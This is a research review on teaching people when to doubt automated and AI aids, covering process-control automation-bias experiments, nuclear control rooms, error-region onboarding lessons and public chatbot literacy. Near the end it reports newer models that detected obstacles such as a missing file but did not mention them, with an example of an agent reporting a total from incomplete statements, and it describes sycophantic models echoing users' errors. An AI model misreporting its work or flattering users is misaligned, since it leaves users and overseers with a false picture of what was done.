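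| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 students who had not seen AFIRA fail, 9 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The difference is only just statistically significant (P = 0.049 on an exact test of these counts). A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to follow the wrong one, although theories of complacency suggest that it should. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

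After the early failure, students' trust in AFIRA fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high throughout. Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for those who had not, and took no longer to decide.

That is close to what a trainer wants, because the students regained their trust in a mostly reliable aid while still checking it. But everything happened in one session of about two hours. An operator may work for months between failures, and the habit of checking may fade over 2,000 correct diagnoses even if it lasts through 20.

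Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so their results cannot show whether practice made people better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones or only more suspicious. Increased suspicion seems less likely here than in the experiments on doctors and chatbot users, because a student who opened the right readings in the simulation and understood them would see that a correct diagnosis was correct. Staged failures may be less useful where users have no such evidence to check, since they can then learn only to doubt the system.

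### Checking without noticing

A person can open the right readings without taking them in. In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 of them one of three versions of AFIRA and had the other 14 work without it. They warned the 42 that AFIRA was not perfect, but it made no mistakes until near the end, when it misdiagnosed a fault. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without AFIRA, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard to recognise.

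Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong. Students who missed the error checked the readings at their usual pace, while those who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults. Looking longer may have helped them notice the contradiction, or they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something odd.

Reichenbach and colleagues investigated this by stopping the simulation as soon as students had responded to the final wrong diagnosis and asking them what they had seen. Of the 11 students who had followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they showed. Three of these students said the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA but followed it anyway,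 and could not clearly explain why.

The four students resemble the drivers on Volvo's test track who hit an object while looking straight at it. A course that teaches operators to open four gauges after every alarm may therefore get them to open the gauges without learning anything from the readings. It might help to have operators say what each reading should be if the diagnosis is right before they look at it, but the Berlin experiments did not test this.

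Someone who catches a wrong diagnosis still has to deal with the fault. In the last part of their experiment, Manzey and colleagues took AFIRA away from everyone. Students who had done the repairs themselves were better at keeping oxygen within range than at the start. Students whose version had done the repairs for them were slightly worse, although they could still diagnose faults. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence weak, but it suggests that two hours of automated repairs can hold back a manual skill. A drill should therefore continue until the operator has stabilised the plant by hand.

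### Results that weaken the case

Two later experiments with simulated plants found smaller benefits from practising with failures. In one, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a test a week later. Some trained with an aid that was always right, some with one that misdiagnosed faults and some with one that missed them. In the test, those whose aid had missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. This agrees with the Berlin result, and their training may have taught them that the aid was right whenever it gave a diagnosis. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test.

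In the other experiment, 40 people trained for three hours on a system that was either completely reliable or right half the time. In the test, the system was either completely reliable or right 60% of the time. Training had no strong effect on performance or complacency. People adapted to the system they were tested on, and those whose test system was completely reliable became complacent.

This is a serious problem for the method, because operators in a well-designed plant will mostly experience a system that works. However, the experiment differed from the Berlin ones. Participants could choose among six levels of automation, and a system that is wrong half the time may teach people to avoid it instead of checking it. One or two surprising failures in an otherwise reliable system may teach something different, but researchers would have to compare the two directly to know.

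If trainers have time to stage only one failure, it should probably be a wrong diagnosis. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let people get used to a perfect aid in a process-control simulation. The aid then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

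That comparison may understate the danger of missed alarms. An operator can see when an aid has disappeared, but an aid that misses a fault looks the same as one with no fault to report. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice the first fault the aid missed, about as many as followed the wrong diagnosis.

Manzey and Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey's experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate. Instructions did little to stop the bias. Participants in every Berlin experiment heard a warning, but between about 20% and 75% of those in the early studies still followed the wrong diagnosis. Experiencing one failure seems to have reduced the errors considerably, but two of the 44 students who experienced one still made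 an error.

### Do licensed crews behave like students?

Licensed operators know their plant far better than a student knows a simulated spacecraft, and their crewmates can correct them. They might therefore need less practice with failures, or benefit more from it because they understand what the readings mean. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that experts can also rely too much on automation.

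The most relevant dispute is over the "lumberjack" model, which predicts that more automation improves routine work and reduces workload but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. An analysis of 18 studies supported the model, but few of those studies involved real operators in realistic settings.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews became more aware of what was happening as automation increased, the opposite of what the model predicts. Neither the expected drop in performance during failures nor the expected effect on workload appeared.

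Some of the model's supporters, including Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, disagreed in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Onnasch and Manzey had also worked on the Berlin experiments. The dispute is about how much to automate, but it bears on training because the Berlin results come from the same kind of simplified task. If crews respond to automation differently from students, they may also respond differently to staged failures.

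Other evidence suggests that the results of simple experiments do carry over to some extent. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe confirmed some laboratory findings with expert participants in a complex, realistic simulation.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied the problem more systematically. According to Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, much of the NRC's guidance on human factors rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Experiments with real operators are difficult because crews can reach a good outcome in many ways, so their actions are hard to compare. To address this, the NRC's researchers put a formerly licensed operator from their own team in charge of each crew. They ran three experiments with novices and then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, which further validated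 the earlier findings.

Novices can therefore stand in for operators on some questions, but the NRC's series has studied matters such as workload, trust and touchscreen use. It has not tested whether staged failures in training make anyone more careful. Watkins and colleagues suggest that training could target particular people. In their simulator studies, participants' prior general attitudes to automation predicted how they used and judged it. Someone who expects automation to be perfect would be an obvious candidate for a staged failure.

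A trial with licensed crews would fit into training they already do. The NRC keeps a database of crews' performance in simulator training, and a power company could add a wrong diagnosis to the next session for a random half of its crews. But the trial would need about 67 crews in each group, far more than one plant has, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 5%, like the one in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could use fewer crews if they measured how many readings each crew checked, because every correct diagnosis would then provide data too.

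### What AI adds to the control room

An AI adviser gives operators one more source of instructions to reconcile with the others. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms. After an hour of training, they dealt with three emergencies, including a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank. Some had procedures on paper, others had them on a screen, and one group also had an AI system that suggested what to do.

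Many people with the AI system followed the on-screen procedures instead of its suggestions. Some used the suggestions only when they had no time to work through a procedure. When the suggestions and the procedures seemed to conflict, people tended to stop using the AI. Others failed to notice a suggestion at first, or skipped crucial steps while following one.

These are the researchers' observations, not a comparison between groups, but they show that operators can use an AI adviser too little as well as too much. Turning to the AI only when time is short is understandable, but it means operators rely on it when they have the least time to check it. Training should therefore cover which source takes priority when the AI and the written procedure disagree, and let operators practise with a case where the AI is right and one where it is wrong.

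Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with what people knew. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. Amazu and colleagues also had a supervisor tell participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but no participant managed to do so while other alarms kept going off.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in six other countries published voluntary guidance for plant owners, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as valves, generators and dams. The guidance warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety problems that the AI misses, misinterpret its outputs and lose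 the manual skills they need when it fails. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

CISA's most useful advice on training is to teach staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if an output is wrong. The Berlin students needed much the same skill. CISA also tells owners to find out in which states an AI system becomes unreliable and how many false alarms it gives for each true one.

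A second source of evidence helps separate real faults from false alarms. Suppose 10 of a plant's 1,000 pumps have a failing bearing, and an AI system flags 90% of the failing pumps and 5% of the healthy ones. It flags 9 failing pumps and about 50 healthy ones, so a flagged pump has about a 15% chance of being faulty. A technician then measures the vibration of each flagged pump. If the reading is high for 90% of the failing pumps and 5% of the healthy ones, about 8 failing pumps and 2 or 3 healthy ones will have a high reading. A flagged pump with a high reading therefore has roughly a 75% chance of being faulty.

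Checking the AI's output works only if the operator's check and the AI tend to be wrong in different cases. If the AI flags pumps because a vibration sensor reads too high, an operator who looks at the same sensor will seem to confirm every false alarm it causes. Lessons on checking the AI's outputs should therefore cover which sensors feed the AI and which gauges are independent of it.

CISA's training advice does not mention staged failures. A plant with a simulator could add them by having the AI miss one fault and misdiagnose another during an ordinary training session, without warning the crew. *Model drift*, in which a system becomes less accurate as the plant changes, deserves its own exercise. The AI's advice could become slightly worse over several sessions, so that operators have to notice a gradual decline. CISA lists drift among the main risks of AI in these settings, and the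 Berlin experiments do not show how well people would detect it, because all the failures in them were sudden.

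## Can lessons be built from a model's own errors?

Lessons built from a model's own errors can teach people where it tends to be wrong, but they have only sometimes improved decisions. In the most successful experiment, a short lesson raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in blurred pictures from 77% to 83%. A similar lesson about a language model made no difference.

Developers can base lessons on test data instead of a trainer's guesses. They run the model on cases with known answers, look for error regions (groups of cases that it often gets wrong) and describe each one in words or examples. Users study these in an *onboarding* lesson, before they first use the system. Searching the test results may turn up failures that nobody expected, whereas control-room trainers can stage only those that someone has thought of.

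Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) point out in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that fixing a model is often hard, because correcting one problem can make it fail somewhere else and the extra training data may be expensive. They see descriptions of a model's weak spots as a way for people to work with it until it is fixed.

### When users know where the errors are

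Cabrera and colleagues tested a version in which users had nothing to remember. They asked 225 online workers to label hotel reviews as genuine or fake, satellite images by type of landscape, or birds by species. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a note whenever a case belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong. The researchers made up the AI's answers so that 95% were right on ordinary cases, 40% on one weak group and 20% on another.

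People who saw the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. On satellite images, where people were right about 90% of the time without help, the notes made no significant difference. People with notes did not do significantly better overall on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers.

The notes clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the groups where it was weak, a pair of similar woodpeckers that it confused 80% of the time. That note almost told people the answer, since a bird the AI labelled as one kind was probably the other. On reviews, the gain came mainly from people trusting the AI more when there was no note.

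Knowing that an answer is probably wrong is of little use unless people also work out what to do about it. Each hotel review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews (87%) by reversing the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepting the rest. On average, they scored below the 73% they would have got by accepting every answer.

A lesson given in advance is harder to use, because people have to remember the pattern and recognise it later. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used the same collection of hotel reviews and a simple model that was right 86% of the time. The model had learned, among other patterns, that people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. In an experiment with 480 people, five groups took different short tutorials on the model's patterns and a sixth had no training.

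After the tutorials, people judged about 60% of reviews correctly. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was significant for only two of them, and carefully chosen examples worked no better than random ones. In interviews with other participants, all four people who had studied only a list of rules felt there were too many to remember. In a second experiment, people took a tutorial and then saw the most informative words coloured in each review, which raised their accuracy to about 70%. These tutorials taught what the model was good at, not its errors, but lessons about errors would also give people patterns to remember.

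### Choosing examples to correct people's habits

If people can remember only a few examples, the choice of examples matters. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) treated this choice as a mathematical problem. They assumed that people judge a new case by similar cases they remember. In their model, a person starts with some habit, such as using the AI's answer whenever they feel unsure. After a lesson, they apply what they learned to any case similar enough to a taught example and keep to their habit everywhere else. If several taught examples are similar enough, the closer ones count for more.

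The algorithm looks for the set of examples, D, that minimises

L(D) = Σ l(M(zᵢ; D), yᵢ).

Here zᵢ is one of a collection of cases with known answers, yᵢ is its right answer, and M(zᵢ; D) is the final answer of a person who has learned from D. The final answer is the AI's if the person relies on it and the person's own otherwise. If the loss, l, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(D) is the number of wrong final answers.

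Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one example at a time, each time choosing the one that prevents the most errors. It also sets which cases each lesson covers, and can require that the same advice be right for all of them.

Suppose a collection has 50 questions on football, 30 on music and 20 on politics. The AI is always right about football and always wrong about the other two. The user trusts it on everything, but would get half the questions on each topic right alone. The user starts with 50 wrong answers. An example about music would lead the user to answer those 30 questions alone, which would prevent 15 errors. An example about politics would prevent 10. One about football would prevent none, because the user already trusts the AI there. The algorithm would select the music example first, then the politics one, and leave football out.

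If people learned this way, and each lesson were right in every case it covered, this step-by-step method would achieve at least 63% of the improvement possible with the best set of examples. To find out how people actually learn, the researchers recruited 150 Mechanical Turk workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest.

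One group of 50 people took a lesson with nine examples. For each example, they answered a question and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then saw two contrasting cases and some typical words from the region, and wrote a rule in their own words. A second group had examples chosen by LIME, an older method based on the words that most influence a model, and a third group had no lesson.

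Only 25 of the 50 people who took the main lesson wrote the right rules. Another 14 described the wrong kind of pattern or made it too broad or too narrow, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 wrote the right rules.

The lesson made almost no difference to people's answers. People who took it scored 58.2 and those with no lesson scored 57.6, on a scale from 0 to 100 for how well an answer's words match the correct answer. However, the comparison put the lesson group at a disadvantage, because only people without the lesson could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Those who wrote the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't, but careful readers may be better at both finding rules and answering questions.

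Half the people missed even these clear patterns, which is discouraging because real models are rarely right or wrong on a whole topic. The researchers had first examined one of the best real models for this task, but they simulated an AI instead, partly because they found only a few small error regions in the real one.

### Having a language model write the rules

Since so many people could not put the pattern into words, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had a language model do it for them. Their method, IntegrAI, starts with records of how people do a task alone and how they use the AI without any training. It turns each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts similar cases close together, and searches for regions where people's habits lead to errors. The value of teaching a rule for a region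 N is its *gain*,

G(N) = Σ [l(yᵢ, hᵢ) − l(yᵢ, rᵢ)],

added up over the cases in N. Here yᵢ is the right answer, hᵢ is the final answer if people follow their habits, and rᵢ is the final answer if they follow the rule, which is either to use the AI or to ignore it. The gain is therefore the number of errors that the rule would prevent.

Suppose people usually ignore the AI on a group of 40 pictures and get 24 right, while the AI gets 34 right. The rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 10. If the AI gets only 20 right on another 40 pictures but people already ignore it there, the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of zero. IntegrAI would not include a lesson on the second group, even though the AI gets half of it wrong.

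IntegrAI keeps a region only if it has a large enough gain, is neither too small nor too large, and contains mostly cases for which the same advice is right. A language model then writes a description from a sample of cases inside and outside the region. The program looks for cases that the description fits badly and adds them to the sample, and the model revises the description.

In one example, the region consisted of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description included the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of cars, because the pictures' captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The program then found a picture of a busy city street at night, which was similar to the description but outside the region. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway.

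The lesson resembles the earlier one, except that people read the description instead of writing their own rule, and repeat any examples they got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, with 50 people in each group and 20 pictures per test. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw recommendations on the screen about whether to use the AI's answer. The table shows how many answers were right:

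| | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after the lesson | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lesson on traffic lights improved accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (P = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People used the AI more often after the lesson, but the AI alone was hardly more accurate than they were, so the gain must have come from their becoming better at the task or at choosing when to use the AI.

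It is less clear that the rules were responsible. A comparison group practised on examples from regions that another algorithm found, with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce the 2.2-point difference between the two lessons. Much of the benefit may have come from practising and seeing the right answers.

The lesson had no benefit on MMLU. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations, shown beside its answers, often indicated uncertainty. People also knew much less than the AI, so they had little to gain by ignoring its answers. The on-screen recommendations may even have done harm, although the 5-point drop was not significant after correction.

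### Which link in the chain is weak?

Stringham and colleagues tried to find out why the MMLU lesson had failed. Such a lesson can work only if the model has error regions, an algorithm can find and describe them, people can learn the descriptions, and the experiment measures what they learned. If any of these conditions isn't met, the result is the same poor score.

They first checked that GPT-3.5 had error regions to teach. The threshold was at least one wrong answer in three, the same as for the school maths problems. Every MMLU maths subject they examined reached it, as did two health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors in health. History and biology had no such regions. A lack of error regions therefore does not explain why the MMLU lesson failed.

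Next, they tested whether four methods could rediscover known groups. Another language model rated how well each description matched a known group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's. For the simplest method, they gave GPT-4o all the questions the model had got wrong and asked what those questions had in common. This method scored 4.5 on MMLU maths and 3.5 on health, while IntegrAI scored 2.4 and 2.7. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25 on any of the models and datasets they tried.

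For a known weakness in multiplying and dividing fractions, one description mentioned multiplication or division with a mix of fractions and whole numbers, and it scored 4. Another mentioned complex fraction arithmetic, "especially addition and subtraction", and scored 2. Someone who learned the second description would check the wrong problems. The scores measure only whether a method found the known groups, so a method that also produced false leads could still score well.

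Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned the use of joint accuracy to judge a lesson. Suppose a lesson teaches someone not to use the AI on 20 questions, 10 of which the AI would get right. If the person also gets 10 right alone, their score does not change, although they have learned what the lesson was meant to teach. The researchers proposed measuring *error predictability* instead, or how accurately a person can say whether the AI is likely to be right or wrong on a question.

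They tried this measure on 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. For each of 20 multiple-choice questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 MMLU experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (0.88 standard deviations, P = 0.0009).

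Stringham and colleagues concluded that teaching error patterns could work, and that the earlier failure may be explained by weak methods for discovering the patterns and by the wrong measure. Their evidence is stronger for the weak methods than for the wrong measure. The experiment had no group that judged the questions twice without a lesson, and it tested people immediately after the lesson.

The scoring may also have inflated the improvement. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the taught patterns, and the right response was "uncertain". Nobody could have known this before the lesson, and the average score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. That alone would raise the overall score by about 16 percentage points (5/20 × 63). The overall score rose by 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and by 11 for those with it. Much of what people learned may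 have been when to choose "uncertain".

The results for particular subjects show how a lesson can mislead:

| Subject | Judged correctly before | Judged correctly after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned facts and elementary maths, and people learned those well. They did not mention moral scenarios but presented the AI as good at questions related to sociology, and people seem to have applied this to moral questions too. They expected the AI to fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lesson and on only 3 afterwards. A good lesson therefore needs near misses, cases that seem to belong to a region but do not, so that people learn where each rule stops applying.

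Error predictability is still a useful measure alongside joint accuracy. A doctor who knows an answer is unreliable can ask a colleague, even if she can't work out the right answer herself. An experiment in which people have to answer alone would miss that benefit. The knowledge may be of little use to someone with nobody to ask, and Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people in that position.

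### Practice needs the right answers

Newer experiments support one part of these lessons, telling people the right answer after each practice case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model. They told the model to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% if it was always wrong.

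Without that feedback, participants followed the inaccurate assistant 48% of the time and the accurate one 38% of the time. They had only five conversations each, but the inaccurate assistant should have been easy to detect because it was wrong in every early conversation. People are unlikely to discover a subtler weakness from conversation alone.

Seeing errors may also put people off a tool without teaching them where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five, but whether the errors were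 on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. The average bid does not measure whether people learned which diagrams to avoid, and the researchers call for experiments that vary how easily people can learn the pattern of errors.

Stating how often the system is wrong might be a simpler kind of lesson. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) raises the possibility that a specific, credible error rate could teach people by itself. In the traffic-light experiment, even people who had no lesson saw a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of picture, including 62% for pictures with one to four traffic lights, so the lesson's benefit was in addition to anything people learned from the card.

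### Keeping the lessons current

Methods for finding errors have advanced since IntegrAI. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that generates new test questions, both to look for new kinds of failure and to explore those it has already found. It then groups the failures into describable patterns. This could uncover weaknesses that analysing the results of a fixed test would miss.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them, instead of by subject. The models shared enough failures for these patterns to predict failures well across models (an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). Part of a lesson might therefore still be valid after a company switches models. But the tasks in a group that is useful to an engineer may share no feature that a user can see, and then the group can't become a lesson.

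A developer can rerun these searches after each update, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with the new model. IntegrAI would also need new records of how people use the updated model, because its lessons depend on people's habits as well as the model's errors. If a chatbot changes every few weeks, the lesson could be out of date before most users take it.

People can also remember only so many lessons. A rule as broad as "be careful with complex problems" covers many errors but also many right answers, while narrow rules soon become too numerous. The MMLU lesson taught seven regions. Showing a reminder when a relevant case comes up would leave people less to remember, but the on-screen recommendations in the 2023 experiments had no clear benefit.

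Stronger models may also leave fewer patterns to teach, as the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on school maths suggested. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's *bias*, its consistent errors, from its *variance*, errors that change between attempts. In a synthetic task, increasing model size reduced bias much more than variance. Users can't learn to expect an error that appears on one attempt and not the next, although such errors could still occur mainly in one recognisable kind of case.

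The method therefore suits a narrow system that seldom changes and tends to fail on cases with features users can see, such as the biopsy-grading program in the French pathology study. A tutorial could pair each difficult slide with a similar one that the program gets right. The method is hardest to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because they change often and people ask them about almost anything.

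## Can the public be taught when to doubt a chatbot?

Short lessons can make people trust chatbots less, but there is little evidence that they make people better at spotting wrong answers. The usual one-line warning that AI can make mistakes seems to have even less effect. Lessons that teach one type of failure and include practice look more promising, but researchers have tested only a few.

### Why the public is hard to train

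A hospital can require new nurses to take a lesson, and a carmaker can lock a driving system until the owner passes a quiz. Nobody has similar power over people who use a chatbot at home. They need no licence, and if one company made them take a course first, many would probably switch to another company's chatbot.

Chatbots also have no fixed task. A lesson on a sepsis alert can list the patients the alert tends to miss, but people may use the same chatbot to understand a blood test and to feel less lonely. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year. Most people lack the medical knowledge to check such answers, so Zhou and colleagues argue that the decision that matters may be whether to ask a chatbot at all.

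Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had added GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and two GPT-6.2 models by mid-November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 models so much in the final days before launch that some early reviews may describe faults the public never encountered. A public course therefore has to teach failures that are likely to persist after an update.

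Experience does not reliably teach people when to doubt a chatbot. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model and found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one experiment, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another participant's 65%. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of users said that catching a chatbot inventing something had left their trust unchanged, while 20% trusted it slightly less and 31% much less.

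### What should a lay user look out for?

Invented facts and sources are the best-known problem. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with false citations written by AI, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice. If lawyers don't check citations, other people won't either. The remedy is to open the source and see whether it supports the claim. In the reviewed studies, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

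*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. The participants ranked items in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, now an old model, then submitted a final version. Their first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items that experts had not chosen. For each extra wrong item in a first ranking, the model's recommendations contained about 0.26 more wrong items on average, so the people who most needed correcting tended to get the worst advice. Part of this link may exist because some situations were hard for both people and the model. Still, the more of a person's errors the model repeated, the worse the person's final ranking was.

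Users can guard against this by leaving their own guess out of the question. Asking "What can cause a headache after exercise?" is safer than asking "My headache is just dehydration, isn't it?" They should also be wary of praise. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

Failures can be harder to see in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models had detected these obstacles, according to the summary of OpenAI's safety report in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI found that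 extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's spending from twelve bank statements. The March file won't open, so the agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total. Every figure in the report may be correct, so rereading it won't reveal the problem. The user has to decide beforehand what a finished job would contain, in this case twelve months, and then count the months in the report.

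### What short lessons and warnings change

Research on teaching lay people to judge AI began before ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin tested a warning about unfamiliar data in a 2021 experiment, then studied brief lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). Zhou and colleagues, summarizing the earlier work, report that such tutorials can reduce over-reliance but that their effects vary between tasks and users. Chatbots are harder to teach people about because users can ask them about anything, while the older experiments mostly had people accept or reject one kind of prediction.

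Companies mostly rely on a one-line warning instead. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. They distinguish *scepticism* (recognising that an answer may need checking), *verification* (checking it) and reliance. Nearly all the studies measured reliance and few measured scepticism, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people felt no doubt, doubted the answer but didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error. Warnings also seem to protect companies less than one might expect. When Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

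*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people that tested defences against a misleading article written by AI. A disclaimer like those on real chatbots had no effect, according to Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?*, and the article swayed people whether or not they knew that AI had written it. Other participants first read material designed to lower their trust in AI. It lowered their general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

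Adding an activity to a lesson may make it more effective. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* used a misleading article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before seeing it, some people read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others also did an exercise. Both lessons reduced the article's influence and general trust in AI. The lesson with the exercise had larger effects, but neither removed the article's influence completely. A test that included accurate articles would show whether the lessons made people doubt those too.

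Blanchard and colleagues are more hopeful about telling people where a system tends to fail. Their main example is an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which notes on the AI's weak spots appeared beside the cases. Because people didn't have to remember the notes, the experiment is weak support for a lesson that they do have to remember.

### Replacing one line with a set of cards

Zhou and colleagues tried giving people much more than a one-line warning. They recruited 500 US adults, and 116 saw only the sentence "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example from a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the response. In one example, someone planning a family with a partner got advice that assumed the partner was a husband.

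Some people got cards about language models in general, and others got cards about health. About half of the 384 people also got cards on how the models work, for instance that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and filled in a survey.

Average trust was clearly lower among people who had seen the cards (2.73 on a five-point scale) than among those who had not (3.13). The health cards lowered trust more than the general ones. The cards on how the models work made no significant difference, which is another reason to doubt that theory is what matters in a lesson.

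The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is not necessarily a bad result, since some people may have been too confident to begin with. But nobody in the experiment had to tell a good answer from a bad one, so it cannot show whether the cards improved anyone's judgement.

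There is one hint that people became more selective about when to trust chatbots, rather than trusting them less for everything. The cards made them less comfortable with chatbots, relative to web search, for medical questions and for help living with an impairment, but made no significant difference for the other three uses. People still preferred chatbots to search for companionship, and that trust may be misplaced. Zhou and colleagues mention suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a lonely user can't look up whether a reply was a good one.

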